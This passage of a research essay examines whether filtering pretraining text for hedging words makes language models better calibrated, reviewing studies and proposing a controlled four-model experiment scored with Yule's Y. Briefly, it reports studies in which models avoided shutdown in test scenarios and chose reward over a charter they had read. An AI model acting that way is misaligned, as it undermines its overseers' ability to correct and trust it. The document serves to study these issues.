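| Plain claims that are true | 640 of 800 (80%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |

In corpus B, a reader who checks only the hedged claims will catch 120 of the 200 errors. In corpus A, checking the same number of hedged claims catches 40, no more than checking 200 claims picked at random. Yet if the claims are equally long and each hedge is one word, the two corpora have the same hedge density, so a hedge filter would give them the same score.

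A developer might now add 1,000 claims from privacy policies and disclaimers to corpus B. If 80% of these are also true, but their writers hedge 40% of them whether they are true or not, the share of hedged claims in the combined text rises from 20% to 30%. Of the 600 hedged claims, 400 (67%) are true, and of the 1,400 plain ones, 1,200 (86%) are true. The gap between plain and hedged claims has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 19. A developer who measured only hedge density would count this as progress, even though a hedge is now a much weaker sign that a claim is false.

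The filter can favor less reliable documents even when writers hedge as sensibly as those in corpus B. These writers hedge 60% of their false claims and 10% of their true ones, so if a fraction f of a document's claims is false, 0.1 + 0.5f of its claims are hedged. A document with 20% false claims has hedges on 20% of its claims, and one with 40% false claims has hedges on 30%. If writers differ only in how much they know, ranking their documents by hedging therefore puts the least reliable first. The hedges are still informative in the document with 40% false claims, where 20% of the hedged claims are true compared with 77% of the plain ones. But the model also learns facts from the text, and this document has twice the share of false claims as the one with fewer hedges.

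Real documents vary in both the writer's knowledge and the writer's style, and the hedge score doesn't distinguish between the two. A document may have many hedges because the writer doesn't know the subject well, or because the writer has a cautious style or a lawyer who worries about liability.

### Keeping registers apart by context

One could object that adding privacy policies shouldn't affect how a model answers medical questions, because language models are very sensitive to context. A model can learn that "may" is common between "we" and "collect your data" in legal notices, and limit that habit to legal notices. In the combined corpus above, a model that could tell the two sources apart would still hedge informatively in text like that in corpus B.

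That a model can learn each register separately is a good objection to the simplest version of the argument, in which all hedging blends into one average. The objection is weaker against the within-type effect, because the filter also selects the more heavily hedged documents within each type. Suppose forum users hedge 20% of their claims overall but 35% in the threads that pass the filter. A model that separates registers perfectly will still learn the 35% rate for forums.

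The register that an assistant's answers resemble also matters. A question followed by an answer looks more like a forum thread than a contract. *Navigating the Grey Area* counted phrases in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile, a public pretraining corpus. "It could be" and "maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. "I'm sure" and "it must be" were more common in questions, appearing 280 times per million words, compared with 104 in answers.

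Many uses of these phrases had little to do with certainty. In the 100 examples the researchers read, people asking questions used "I'm sure" to admit ignorance or to show that they belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". People answering used "I think" 25 times to give an instruction or a correction politely. In a separate sample of 100 uses of "100%", only 3 meant complete certainty, while 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

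The researchers had searched the training text because of an unexpected result. They had taken trivia questions from four sets, started each answer with one of 50 phrases, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and let GPT-3 finish it. GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases expressing doubt, but only 40% after phrases expressing certainty. On one set, its accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". GPT-4 also did better after hedges than after emphatic phrases, though the gap was smaller, at 82.2% to 79.3%.

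The researchers suggest that GPT-3 had picked up the habits of its training text. Hedges go with answers on such sites and "I'm sure" goes with questions, so a hedge may make a correct answer a more likely continuation. If so, the model was using the hedge partly as a sign of the kind of post it appeared in, which is the concern with a hedge filter. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result and didn't test it by training a model on text with different habits. They did rule out the predictability of the phrases as an explanation, since it had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). The models date from 2023 and earlier, and current models may handle such phrases better.

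Training on one register at a time gives more direct evidence that register affects what a model learns. For *Register Always Matters*, Myntti and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens from a single register, such as discussion forums, instructions, news or song lyrics. They kept the model design and training settings the same, so any differences should come mainly from the text. Among these models, those trained on instructions and on descriptions of things or people did best. The one trained on opinion, which covers reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, came fourth, and the forum model was noticeably worse. A model trained on the unfiltered mix beat every single-register model.

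Strengths also differed by subject. Instructions helped with physical reasoning but left the model barely above chance on tests of world knowledge, while stories and news helped with social situations but not with science. These results make it plausible that changing the mix of registers would also affect how a model phrases its claims. The experiment can't show this because all nine benchmarks were multiple-choice or sentence-completion tests, and none measured hedging. Giving the same models open questions and counting hedges would be a fairly easy way to find out whether the forum model hedges more, and whether it does so on the questions it gets wrong.

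In the experiment, the researchers also combined the best registers, and average scores fell when they replaced some of the instructions, descriptions and opinion in that mix with discussion forums. A hedge filter that raised the share of forum text could also lower average scores, whatever its effect on the model's honesty.

### Calibrated probabilities and hedged words

A second objection is that pretraining may already give a model some idea of when it is likely to be wrong, because predicting text well requires it to assign sensible probabilities. If so, the model would only need to learn to put this into words, not learn it from hedges, and more examples of hedging might help with that.

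There is decent evidence that models hold usable information about their own reliability, at least when they choose from a fixed list of answers and someone combines the results from several wordings. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* gave models sets of statements that differed only in the answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and compared their probabilities. The raw probabilities were overconfident. For OPT-6.7B, an older model with 6.7 billion parameters, confidence differed from accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average. Averaging confidence over five rewordings of each statement reduced the gap to 2.4 points. Every model above a billion parameters came within about 10 points on its best measure.

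Models have more trouble putting that information into words. In the same experiments, inserting "certainly" into the statements made two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models less overconfident, the opposite of what the word should do. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a confidence percentage, gave a near-maximum one more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of word probabilities in the same kind of model separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better. The paper also cites research that found separate internal signals for how likely an answer is to be correct and for how confident the model sounds.

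Training text may be part of the reason for this disconnect. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) presents a method for tracing a model's stated confidence back to its training data. For each answer, the method finds ten training examples that resemble the question and answer and ten that resemble the expression of confidence, then estimates which set had more influence on the stated confidence. The first set should have more influence if the model based its confidence on what it knew about the subject. The researchers found that models did not base their confidence fully on such knowledge and seemed partly to imitate how people sound when they are certain. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. This is the kind of imitation we would expect if the argument is right, though estimates of influence are indirect and similar wording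 is a rough guide to what a model drew on.

The objection also confuses calibration about whether a writer will hedge with calibration about whether a claim is true. Next-token training rewards accurate prediction of the text, including its hedges. If writers in corpus A hedge 20% of their claims at random, a perfect predictor gives every claim a 20% chance of being hedged, and so is well calibrated about the writers' hedging. When it writes its own answers, it will also hedge about 20% of its claims at random, and the hedges will be useless to its users. Filtering for denser hedging raises the percentage, but the hedges are still random.

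Corpus B would teach something better, because the model can lower its prediction error on it by learning what makes a writer doubt a claim. The model's own uncertainty may be one clue, and it is a stronger clue the more often writers doubt the same claims the model is uncertain about.

### Answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the two-corpora example. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. To find out which questions it already knew, they showed it a few examples, sampled 12 answers to each question, and treated questions with more wrong answers as more unfamiliar.

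They then made three versions of the training set. In the first, every question came with its correct answer. In the second, familiar questions kept the correct answer and unfamiliar ones had "I don't know" instead. The third had as many "I don't know" answers as the second, but they assigned them to questions at random.

The models' training data differed only in where the phrase "I don't know" appeared. As new questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers, while the second answered "I don't know" more often. The third, whose training data had the right amount of doubt but in the wrong places, said "I don't know" about as often on questions it could answer as on those it couldn't.

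Kang and colleagues explain this with what they call a blind guess. When a question is unfamiliar, the model can't learn the link between question and answer, but it can reduce its training error by learning which answers usually go with unfamiliar questions. The blind guess is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total error over the unfamiliar training examples. They predicted that the model would use this same distribution whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

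Another experiment used multiple-choice questions. When the correct option on the unfamiliar training questions was always B or C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions drifted towards an even split between B and C. Its predictions on familiar questions were unaffected.

The same thing happened with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a score. In one version, a correct answer earned 2 points, and both a wrong answer and an abstention lost 3. Guessing could never score worse than abstaining, and the model learned to guess. In the other, abstaining scored 0. If p is the chance of being right, a guess then scores 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 60%. That model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions.

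These results are the strongest evidence here that the placement of doubt matters more than its amount. However, they come from fine-tuning, which uses a small and uniform dataset compared with a pretraining corpus. They also concern "I don't know", which is a refusal to answer, rather than hedges, which weaken an answer the model still gives. In the successful version, the researchers decided where to place the phrase by testing what this particular model knew, which nobody did when writing web pages.

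The blind guess suggests an argument in the filter's favour. Researchers tend to hedge new findings, which appear in few documents and so are unfamiliar to a model. Textbook writers tend to state facts plainly, and those facts appear in many documents. A corpus containing both might teach a model to hedge what it doesn't know.

To learn to hedge unfamiliar claims and state familiar ones plainly, a model needs examples of both. A hedge filter would weaken this lesson by removing many of the textbooks, which supply the plain familiar claims. Research papers also state many unfamiliar details without a hedge, such as doses, dates and sample sizes. A model that copied this style when it didn't know a detail would make up a number and state it confidently. It is hard to guess without an experiment whether the helpful pattern or the harmful one would affect the model more.

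### Uncertainty markers in a synthetic corpus

One recent project built expressions of doubt into its pretraining text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The project combined pretraining and post-training in a single stage, so no later step could have taught the models trained on SYNTH to hedge, or removed the habit.

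Many examples in the corpus contain a question, a short trace of reasoning and an answer. The traces use special symbols to mark individual claims as certain or uncertain. The developers aimed for 20% of the questions to lead to a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model learns to answer everything if every question in its training corpus has a confident answer.

To test whether the symbols meant anything, the researchers asked their models about each of 500 people, places and other subjects from the training articles. They split each answer into single claims, checked these against the subject's Wikipedia article, and compared answers whose traces had mostly "certain" symbols with those that had mostly "uncertain" ones.

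| Model | Factual score, mostly "certain" | Factual score, mostly "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million parameters | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| About 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| About 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, about 1 billion active at a time | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In the three larger models, answers were less accurate when the trace contained uncertain symbols. In the smallest model, the symbols were unrelated to accuracy. That model listed slightly fewer facts when its trace was uncertain, 10.6 instead of 11.7 per subject, so it had learned to write less without learning when it was wrong. A model that says less but is no more reliable is fairly close to being noncommittal. The table does not show that this problem disappears with size, because the accuracy gap between certain and uncertain answers does not grow steadily. Among the three larger models, the gap is widest at 350 million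 parameters and narrowest at 600 million.

The scores are close to the paper's overall figures for a measure that counts a fact against the model if the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. Some of the drop may therefore come from vaguer answers instead of false ones.

A further test supports the idea that the models had learned something about the limits of their knowledge. The largest model declined to describe 20% of subjects from the training articles but 67% of subjects from outside them. A model of similar active size trained on web text declined only 7% of the outside subjects, but declining was less often warranted because the web covers many of them and 81% of the model's checkable facts were right.

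This counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument. The model that wrote the traces was given the source paragraph, so its symbols could not have recorded the mistakes that a much smaller model would later make. The symbols still became somewhat informative about those mistakes.

But SYNTH is synthetic data, so its developers could choose where to express doubt, whereas a hedge filter can only select from existing text. Each of SYNTH's symbols also has one purpose, while "may" on the web can express doubt, grant permission or protect a company from complaints. The developers did not train a comparison model on traces with the symbols shuffled, so it remains unclear how much the symbols' placement contributed. A 600-million-parameter model they trained without any traces scored 9.1 points lower on a test of truthfulness, but removing the traces removed the reasoning as well as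 the symbols.

### Whether the effect would survive post-training

Most models go through several more stages of training before anyone uses them. Besides reinforcement learning, these include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and preference training, in which it learns which of two answers people or a reward model preferred. Any of these stages could erase a hedging habit from pretraining, and there is reason to think they would at least reduce it.

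Zhou and colleagues found a preference for plain answers both in a reward model and in the human judgements used to train it. In the datasets they examined, hedging phrases appeared in 4.47% of the answers people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. The difference is small, but preference training repeats it over a very large number of comparisons.

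However, removing hedges does not make the remaining ones more informative. Suppose a model's answers follow the pattern of corpus B, and post-training removes half of its hedges at random. Of the remaining 100 hedged answers, 40% are still true. The plain answers now include 60 errors that used to carry a warning, so the share of them that is true falls from 90% to 84%. If the answers follow corpus A, both shares stay at 80%. Post-training that discourages hedging in general can hide a noncommittal habit but can't make it calibrated. Experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that post-training could do so by rewarding doubt where it is warranted.

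Several recent experiments bear on whether habits from pretraining last, though none measured hedging. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 biases in decision-making, such as preferring a treatment described by its survival rate to the same treatment described by its death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, and versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text, so comparing them can't show that the text was responsible.

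Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a more controlled experiment that changed only the training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the corpus, in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. They then gave the models scenarios with a good and a bad option, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the model without the added documents chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model with them did so 9% of the time. After identical post-training, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the figures were 34% and 9%.

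A 1% change in the text left a large difference even after post-training. But the documents were about exactly the behaviour the test measured, and many described situations close to the test questions. A hedge filter changes the style of text about other subjects, and a model might not generalise from that style to how an assistant should answer.

The same study gives a reason not to assume that habits from pretraining simply carry over after post-training. Another model was pretrained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, it chose the bad option 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary model, but after post-training it chose it less often than the ordinary model did. The researchers suggest that more examples of a behaviour in pretraining can make it easier for post-training to remove. If hedging worked like this, a model trained on a hedge-filtered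 corpus could end up hedging less than one trained on an unfiltered corpus.

A habit can also weaken without disappearing. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-32B, both fine-tuned towards better behaviour. One was first trained on documents about the intended behaviour, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning called midtraining. During further training on harmless, unrelated data, the behaviour wore off in both versions, but more slowly in the midtrained one. Each version had only one run, so chance could account for some of the difference.

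The kind of post-training matters too. In the experiments for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), models read about a written charter during midtraining and later had to choose between an option that fitted the charter and one that paid better. After supervised fine-tuning, the charter text raised the share of choices that fitted it by 34%. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and models learned to prefer the money whether or not they had read the text. When models did write out their reasoning, those that had read the text sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then took the money anyway, so they still had the information but no longer acted on it.

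A model trained on text filtered by hedge density might know how cautious writers phrase things and still answer plainly, or the reverse, depending on what the last stage of training rewarded. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, often on problems with answers a program can check. If the program checks only the final answer, "42" and "it may be 42" earn the same reward, so the training does not directly encourage more informative hedges.

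It could still change hedging as a side effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found this kind of effect with refusals of harmful requests. The researchers made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on a different 500 million tokens at the end of pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then had the same supervised fine-tuning.

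At that point the copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. All of them then went through preference training, which was again the same for each copy. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The researchers also trained these two copies with reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both learned it equally well, but the web copy again lost far more of its refusals.

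A developer who compared a hedge-filtered model with an unfiltered one after supervised fine-tuning could therefore find no difference but still see one later. The timing of the filter may also matter. The safety text protected refusals only when the model was trained on it last, and the effect almost disappeared when those final tokens equaled only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training text. If hedging behaves similarly, filtering the last part of pretraining could have more influence than its share of the text suggests, and filtering the earlier part could have less. Lu and colleagues used very small models and short training runs, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to their sizes in a large model.

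## Testing whether a model hedges when it should

To find out how a hedge filter affects a model, a developer has to train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then compare their answers. This comparison would show whether the filter changes the answers, but not whether the change comes from the new mix of document types or from which documents the filter keeps within each type. Training two more models can separate these effects.

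### Four training sets

| Model | Mix of document types | Choice of documents within each type |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Random |
| B | The filter's | By hedge score |
| C | The filter's | Random |
| D | Original | By hedge score |

B uses the ordinary hedge filter, with one cut-off for the whole corpus. All four models have the same design and train on the same number of tokens from the same pool. If the filter keeps 15% of the text, 30 billion tokens of filtered text require a pool of 200 billion. Wettig and colleagues have already trained models like C for two quality filters. FineWeb-Edu's mix alone recovered 73% of the filter's gain on MMLU.

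The difference between models C and A (C − A) measures the effect of the changed mix alone. If C hedges more than A, the cause is the extra academic writing or forum text, because nobody chose C's documents by hedge score. B − C measures the added effect of choosing the more heavily hedged documents once the mix has changed. The two differences add up to the filter's whole effect, B − A, and correspond to the between-type and within-type effects on the corpus's hedge density.

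D − A measures the effect of choosing hedged documents when the mix stays the same. It may not equal B − C, partly because B and D select documents differently. If 60% of academic writing passes B's cut-off, as in the earlier worked example, B contains many papers with ordinary hedge rates. D takes only the top 15% of academic writing, so its papers are much more heavily hedged.

C should match B's topics as well as its document types. Otherwise, a shift towards medical pages would look like an effect of choosing hedged documents. Differences in length could confound the comparison in the same way, because short documents pass the filter more easily. The developer could match document lengths within each type, or at least check whether B gives shorter answers than C.

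Two models trained on the same text from different random starting points will also hedge at slightly different rates, so a small difference between A and B may be due to chance. Training A and B three times each would show how large such chance differences are. This would be practical with models of about 1 billion parameters, the size Wettig and colleagues used, though finding no effect at that size wouldn't rule one out in a larger model.

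### Testing before and after post-training

The developer should test all four models after pretraining and again after post-training, which should use the same examples and rewards for each model. The first test shows what the models learned from the pretraining text, and the second shows what users would see. If post-training has several stages, the developer should test the models after each one, because a difference may appear only in a later stage, as it did for Lu and colleagues.

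Before post-training, a model continues text and may not answer a question at all. The usual remedy is to put a few answered questions in the prompt, but if none of those answers are hedged, the model probably won't hedge either. The developer could run the test with two prompts, one with no hedged answers and one with hedges in half of them.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) shows why the first test is worth running. Chen, Lian and colleagues trained a model with 318 million parameters on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language Chinese writers used until the early 20th century, and gave it no post-training. They measured how well it predicted descriptions of 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones. Its perplexity was 31.3 for the real events and 74.7 for the invented, so it had learned something about which events were real.

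Its wording didn't reflect this. Phrases such as "not known" appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what a reader would want. The researchers trace this to a convention in the old texts, in which an official says "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer. The model had apparently learned to use the phrase in the kind of exchange where it usually occurs.

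This is close to the failure a hedge filter might cause, but the evidence is limited. The two percentages are averages over seven snapshots of one training run, and the researchers call the difference suggestive. The unfamiliar questions also lacked the patterns that go with the formula, so their form may have mattered more than the model's ignorance. A test of the four models should therefore use the same wording for real and invented questions, apart from the names.

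### Why a higher hedge rate proves nothing

Suppose model A hedges 10% of its answers and model B hedges 40%. If the extra hedges are all on answers that B gets right, the filter has made B less useful.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compares direct answers with a baseline called Hedged QA. In one test with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the calibration error, which measures the gap between expressed confidence and accuracy, was 0.239 for direct answers and 0.251 for hedged ones. The paper's method reduced it to between 0.109 and 0.120. Across the other models and datasets, Hedged QA brought limited and inconsistent improvements. The researchers had more reason to refine their own method than the baseline, but the result shows that hedging can increase without improving calibration.

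Hedging can also make correct answers less likely to be accepted. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested a system that hedged its turns in a shared task when its own measure of uncertainty was high. Of the turns it flagged, 69% were wrong. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on the flagged turns that were wrong, and from 87% to 49% on those that were correct. These figures are rough, since the overall differences between the conditions were not statistically significant, but they suggest that hedging a correct answer can do more harm than hedging a wrong one does good.

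The developer needs to know whether each answer is right and whether it contains a hedge. Counting the four combinations gives the hedge rate for right and wrong answers, and the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers.

### Calculating Yule's Y

Yule's Y, a measure that the statistician Udny Yule published in 1912, combines the four counts into one number:

Y = (√(hedged wrong × plain right) − √(hedged right × plain wrong)) / (√(hedged wrong × plain right) + √(hedged right × plain wrong))

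The score is 1 if the model hedges every wrong answer and no right ones, 0 if hedging is unrelated to correctness, and −1 if the model hedges every right answer and no wrong ones.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. Both hedge 400 answers and get 600 right.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged and wrong | 160 | 300 |
| Hedged and right | 240 | 100 |
| Plain and wrong | 240 | 100 |
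| Plain and right | 360 | 500 |
| Accuracy of hedged answers | 60% | 25% |
| Accuracy of plain answers | 60% | 83% |

For Model 1, both square roots are √57,600, or 240, so Y is 0. For Model 2, the first square root is √150,000, or 387.3, and the second is √10,000, or 100. Y is therefore 287.3/487.3, or 0.59. The models have the same hedge rate and accuracy, but only Model 2's hedges help a user decide which answers to check.

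Y can also mislead because it ignores how often the model hedges. Suppose a third model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right and hedges only 10 answers, 9 of which are wrong. Its Y is 0.58, almost the same as Model 2's, even though it doesn't hedge 391 of its 400 errors. Because so few answers have hedges, the 95% margin of error is about 0.35, compared with 0.05 for Model 2. Post-training often removes hedges, which makes this problem likely, so the developer could add a second round of questions with an instruction to express any doubt.

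A model can also get a positive Y by hedging more in harder subjects. Suppose a model answers 500 medical questions, gets half of them wrong and hedges on a random 60% of its answers. It also answers 500 geography questions, gets 30% wrong and hedges on a random 20%. Y is 0 within each subject but 0.09 across all 1,000 questions. Hedging more in a difficult subject is mildly useful, but a model could learn to do that from the cautious style of medical writing without knowing which of its medical answers are wrong. Calculating Y separately for each subject would show whether this had happened.

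With these measures, the four models might produce the following results, which are invented:

| Model | Hedge rate | Yule's Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.25 |
| B | 32% | 0.10 |
| C | 25% | 0.10 |
| D | 16% | 0.27 |

Here the changed mix raises the hedge rate by 15 percentage points and lowers Y by 0.15 (C − A). Choosing hedged documents within types adds 7 points and leaves Y unchanged (B − C). With the original mix, the same selection adds 6 points and raises Y by 0.02 (D − A), which is too little to distinguish from chance with 1,000 questions. The developer would conclude that the new mix had mostly taught the model to hedge without regard to its errors. If C had matched A and B had a higher Y than both, the filter would be doing what the developer wanted.

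### Claims, abstentions and borrowed phrases

Developers can test whether a model has become vague by asking open questions, such as "What do you know about this town?", and counting the checkable claims in each answer. Short factual questions don't show this. Suppose model A makes 12 checkable claims per answer and gets 9 right, while model B makes 5 and gets 4 right. B is more accurate, at 80% compared with 75%, but gives the user less than half as many correct claims. A sentence such as "the town may have various historical connections" contains a hedge but no checkable claim, so it would raise B's hedge rate without affecting its accuracy.

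To measure abstention, the developer needs questions that a model can answer and questions that it can't. The four models will know different facts because they were trained on different text, so each needs its own list of known questions. The developer can sample a dozen answers to each question from each model, as Kang and colleagues did, and count a question as known if most of the answers are right. Questions about invented people and places can serve as unknown questions for all four models. A model that abstains on 30% of both known and unknown questions hasn't learned when to abstain.

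Abstentions also affect the error rate, so the rate means little without the share of questions the model answered. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) removed a key detail from factual questions, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five models answered 98.3% of the complete questions and 66.3% of the incomplete ones. The error rate among the questions they answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, and it would have risen further if the models had guessed more often on the hardest questions.

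Abstentions are easy to mislabel. Two raters in that study agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both had scored for correctness, but both marked many requests for the missing detail as wrong answers. Their agreement rate did not reveal the mistake because they had both made it. The researchers later changed 247 labels from right or wrong to abstained.

To check whether the style of a document type has spread to unrelated answers, the developer could list phrases typical of each type, such as "results may vary", "further research is needed" and "consult your doctor", and look for them in answers to questions that don't call for them, such as what temperature water boils at. If C uses them more often than A, the changed mix is the likely cause. Searching the answers for longer runs of words that are common in the training text would catch phrases that aren't on the list.

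There is indirect evidence that such habits carry over. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in news, books, Reddit comments, research papers and other text. Expressions common in these texts also tended to be common in answers from six commercial models, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. The study couldn't determine whether the models had trained on those texts, and the texts and the models might both simply reflect ordinary English.

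### Hedging on wrong answers in current models

Studies of current models give a developer some idea of what scores to expect. Sadi and colleagues tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 questions, each in a complete and an incomplete version. The researchers didn't ask the models to express confidence, so any hedges were unprompted.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged ones 40.2%. Hedging was therefore somewhat informative (Yule's Y of about 0.24), but three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. When a question lacked a key detail and the models guessed, they hedged their wrong answers about as often as on complete questions (27.3% and 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance).

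The same hedges look almost useless when measured by AUROC, which Sadi and colleagues report as 0.56. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more cautious wording than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means the wording is no help in telling them apart. The value is low partly because most answers have no hedge, so many pairs tie. The third model in the worked example, which hedges 10 answers in 1,000, has an AUROC of 0.51 and a Y of 0.58. AUROC is better for judging how much the hedges help across all answers, and Y is better for judging how well the model places the hedges it uses.

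Hedge rates also vary widely between models given the same task. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), 67% of a Qwen model's answers contained no hedge word, compared with 29% of a Llama model's. The paper calls this a weakness in coverage. It compares accuracy at three levels of hedging instead of calculating a calibration error for the hedges, because words like "probably" have no fixed numerical value.

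A model's hedging can depend as much on the role it is playing as on the question. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and told them to play roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. Across models and roles, Yule's Y ranged from perfect use of hedges to use in the wrong direction on the same questions. When the role was a citizen speaking to a monarch, the models almost always expressed some degree of certainty. These six models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, but their sensitivity to roles is a reason to test the four models in more than one setting.

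Their values of Y aren't comparable with the 0.24 above, because they compared hedges with emphatic expressions such as "I am sure", whereas the formula here compares hedges with all other answers. A model that hedges some answers and states the rest plainly has no score on their version.

### Whether a hedge means the same thing each time

A model could use hedges in its own way and still be useful, as long as it used them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80% sure, users could learn to read "perhaps" as 80%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests 13 models for this consistency on 11 datasets.

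They told each model to answer briefly and, when unsure, to use at most one expression of uncertainty per sentence. To estimate the model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that didn't contradict the sentence. They averaged these estimates over all sentences containing "perhaps" to get the model's internal confidence for "perhaps" on that dataset. They treated the absence of a hedge as another expression with its own average.

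They checked how well these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset and from others. They also measured how consistently each model ranked its expressions from least to most confident across datasets, with a score of 1 meaning the same order every time and 0 meaning no relation. The table covers the five models for which the paper's main text reports rankings both with and without plain sentences.

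| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Agreement in ranking | Agreement without plain sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The errors, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, were larger on other datasets for all 13 models, so "perhaps" can express a different level of confidence in answers about one subject than in answers about another. For four of these five models, much of the apparent consistency in the rankings came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The models were much less consistent about whether "possibly" expressed more or less confidence than "perhaps".

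The models' confidence was also similar across different expressions, so readers could learn little from which hedge a model chose. Telling the models in the prompt that they had good insight into their own uncertainty reduced the differences further in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried it on. Their results support scoring the four models on whether they hedge at all, as Yule's Y does, before interpreting particular words.

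Liu and Cohan measured whether a model's hedging matches its own confidence, not whether its answers are right. A model that confidently repeats the same false answer in every sample without hedging would do well on their measure and badly on Y. In most of the models, the confidence behind an expression rose and fell with accuracy on the dataset, which fits the earlier example of hedging by subject. A developer would need both measures to tell whether a model is confident in its wrong answers or has low confidence that its wording doesn't show.

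### Performed hesitancy in essays

In longer answers, a model can sound thoughtful about uncertainty without qualifying any particular claim. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) calls this performed hesitancy and contrasts it with genuine markers, which tie a claim to evidence or limit how strongly the writer asserts it. For example, "Some studies suggest that lack of sleep may impair memory" has genuine markers, while a remark about how complex a question is would be performed hesitancy.

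Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The human essays all date from before November 2022, to exclude help from chatbots. The last column of the table below is the sum of the two published averages.

| Writers | Genuine markers per sentence | Performed markers per sentence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
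| Experts | 0.283 | 0.057 | 0.340 |
| Non-experts | 0.182 | 0.058 | 0.240 |
| Models | 0.242 | 0.114 | 0.356 |

The models used performed markers about twice as often as either group of people. Counting both kinds of marker together would put the models slightly above the experts and hide this difference. The models also left the question open at the end of 24.0% of their essays, compared with 2.7% for the experts. These endings could reflect real uncertainty, but Bakhshi suggests that phrases such as "remains an open question" may be a learned habit.

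The models had instructions to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have increased either kind of marker. A language model labelled the essays, and Bakhshi didn't measure how well its labels agreed with people's. The labels also depend on wording, so a "might" can count as genuine even if the writer has no doubt. Applying the distinction to the four models could show whether filtering adds qualifications or only a cautious tone, but the developer would still have to check the claims to see if the qualifications were in the right places.

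### Hedge counters in audits

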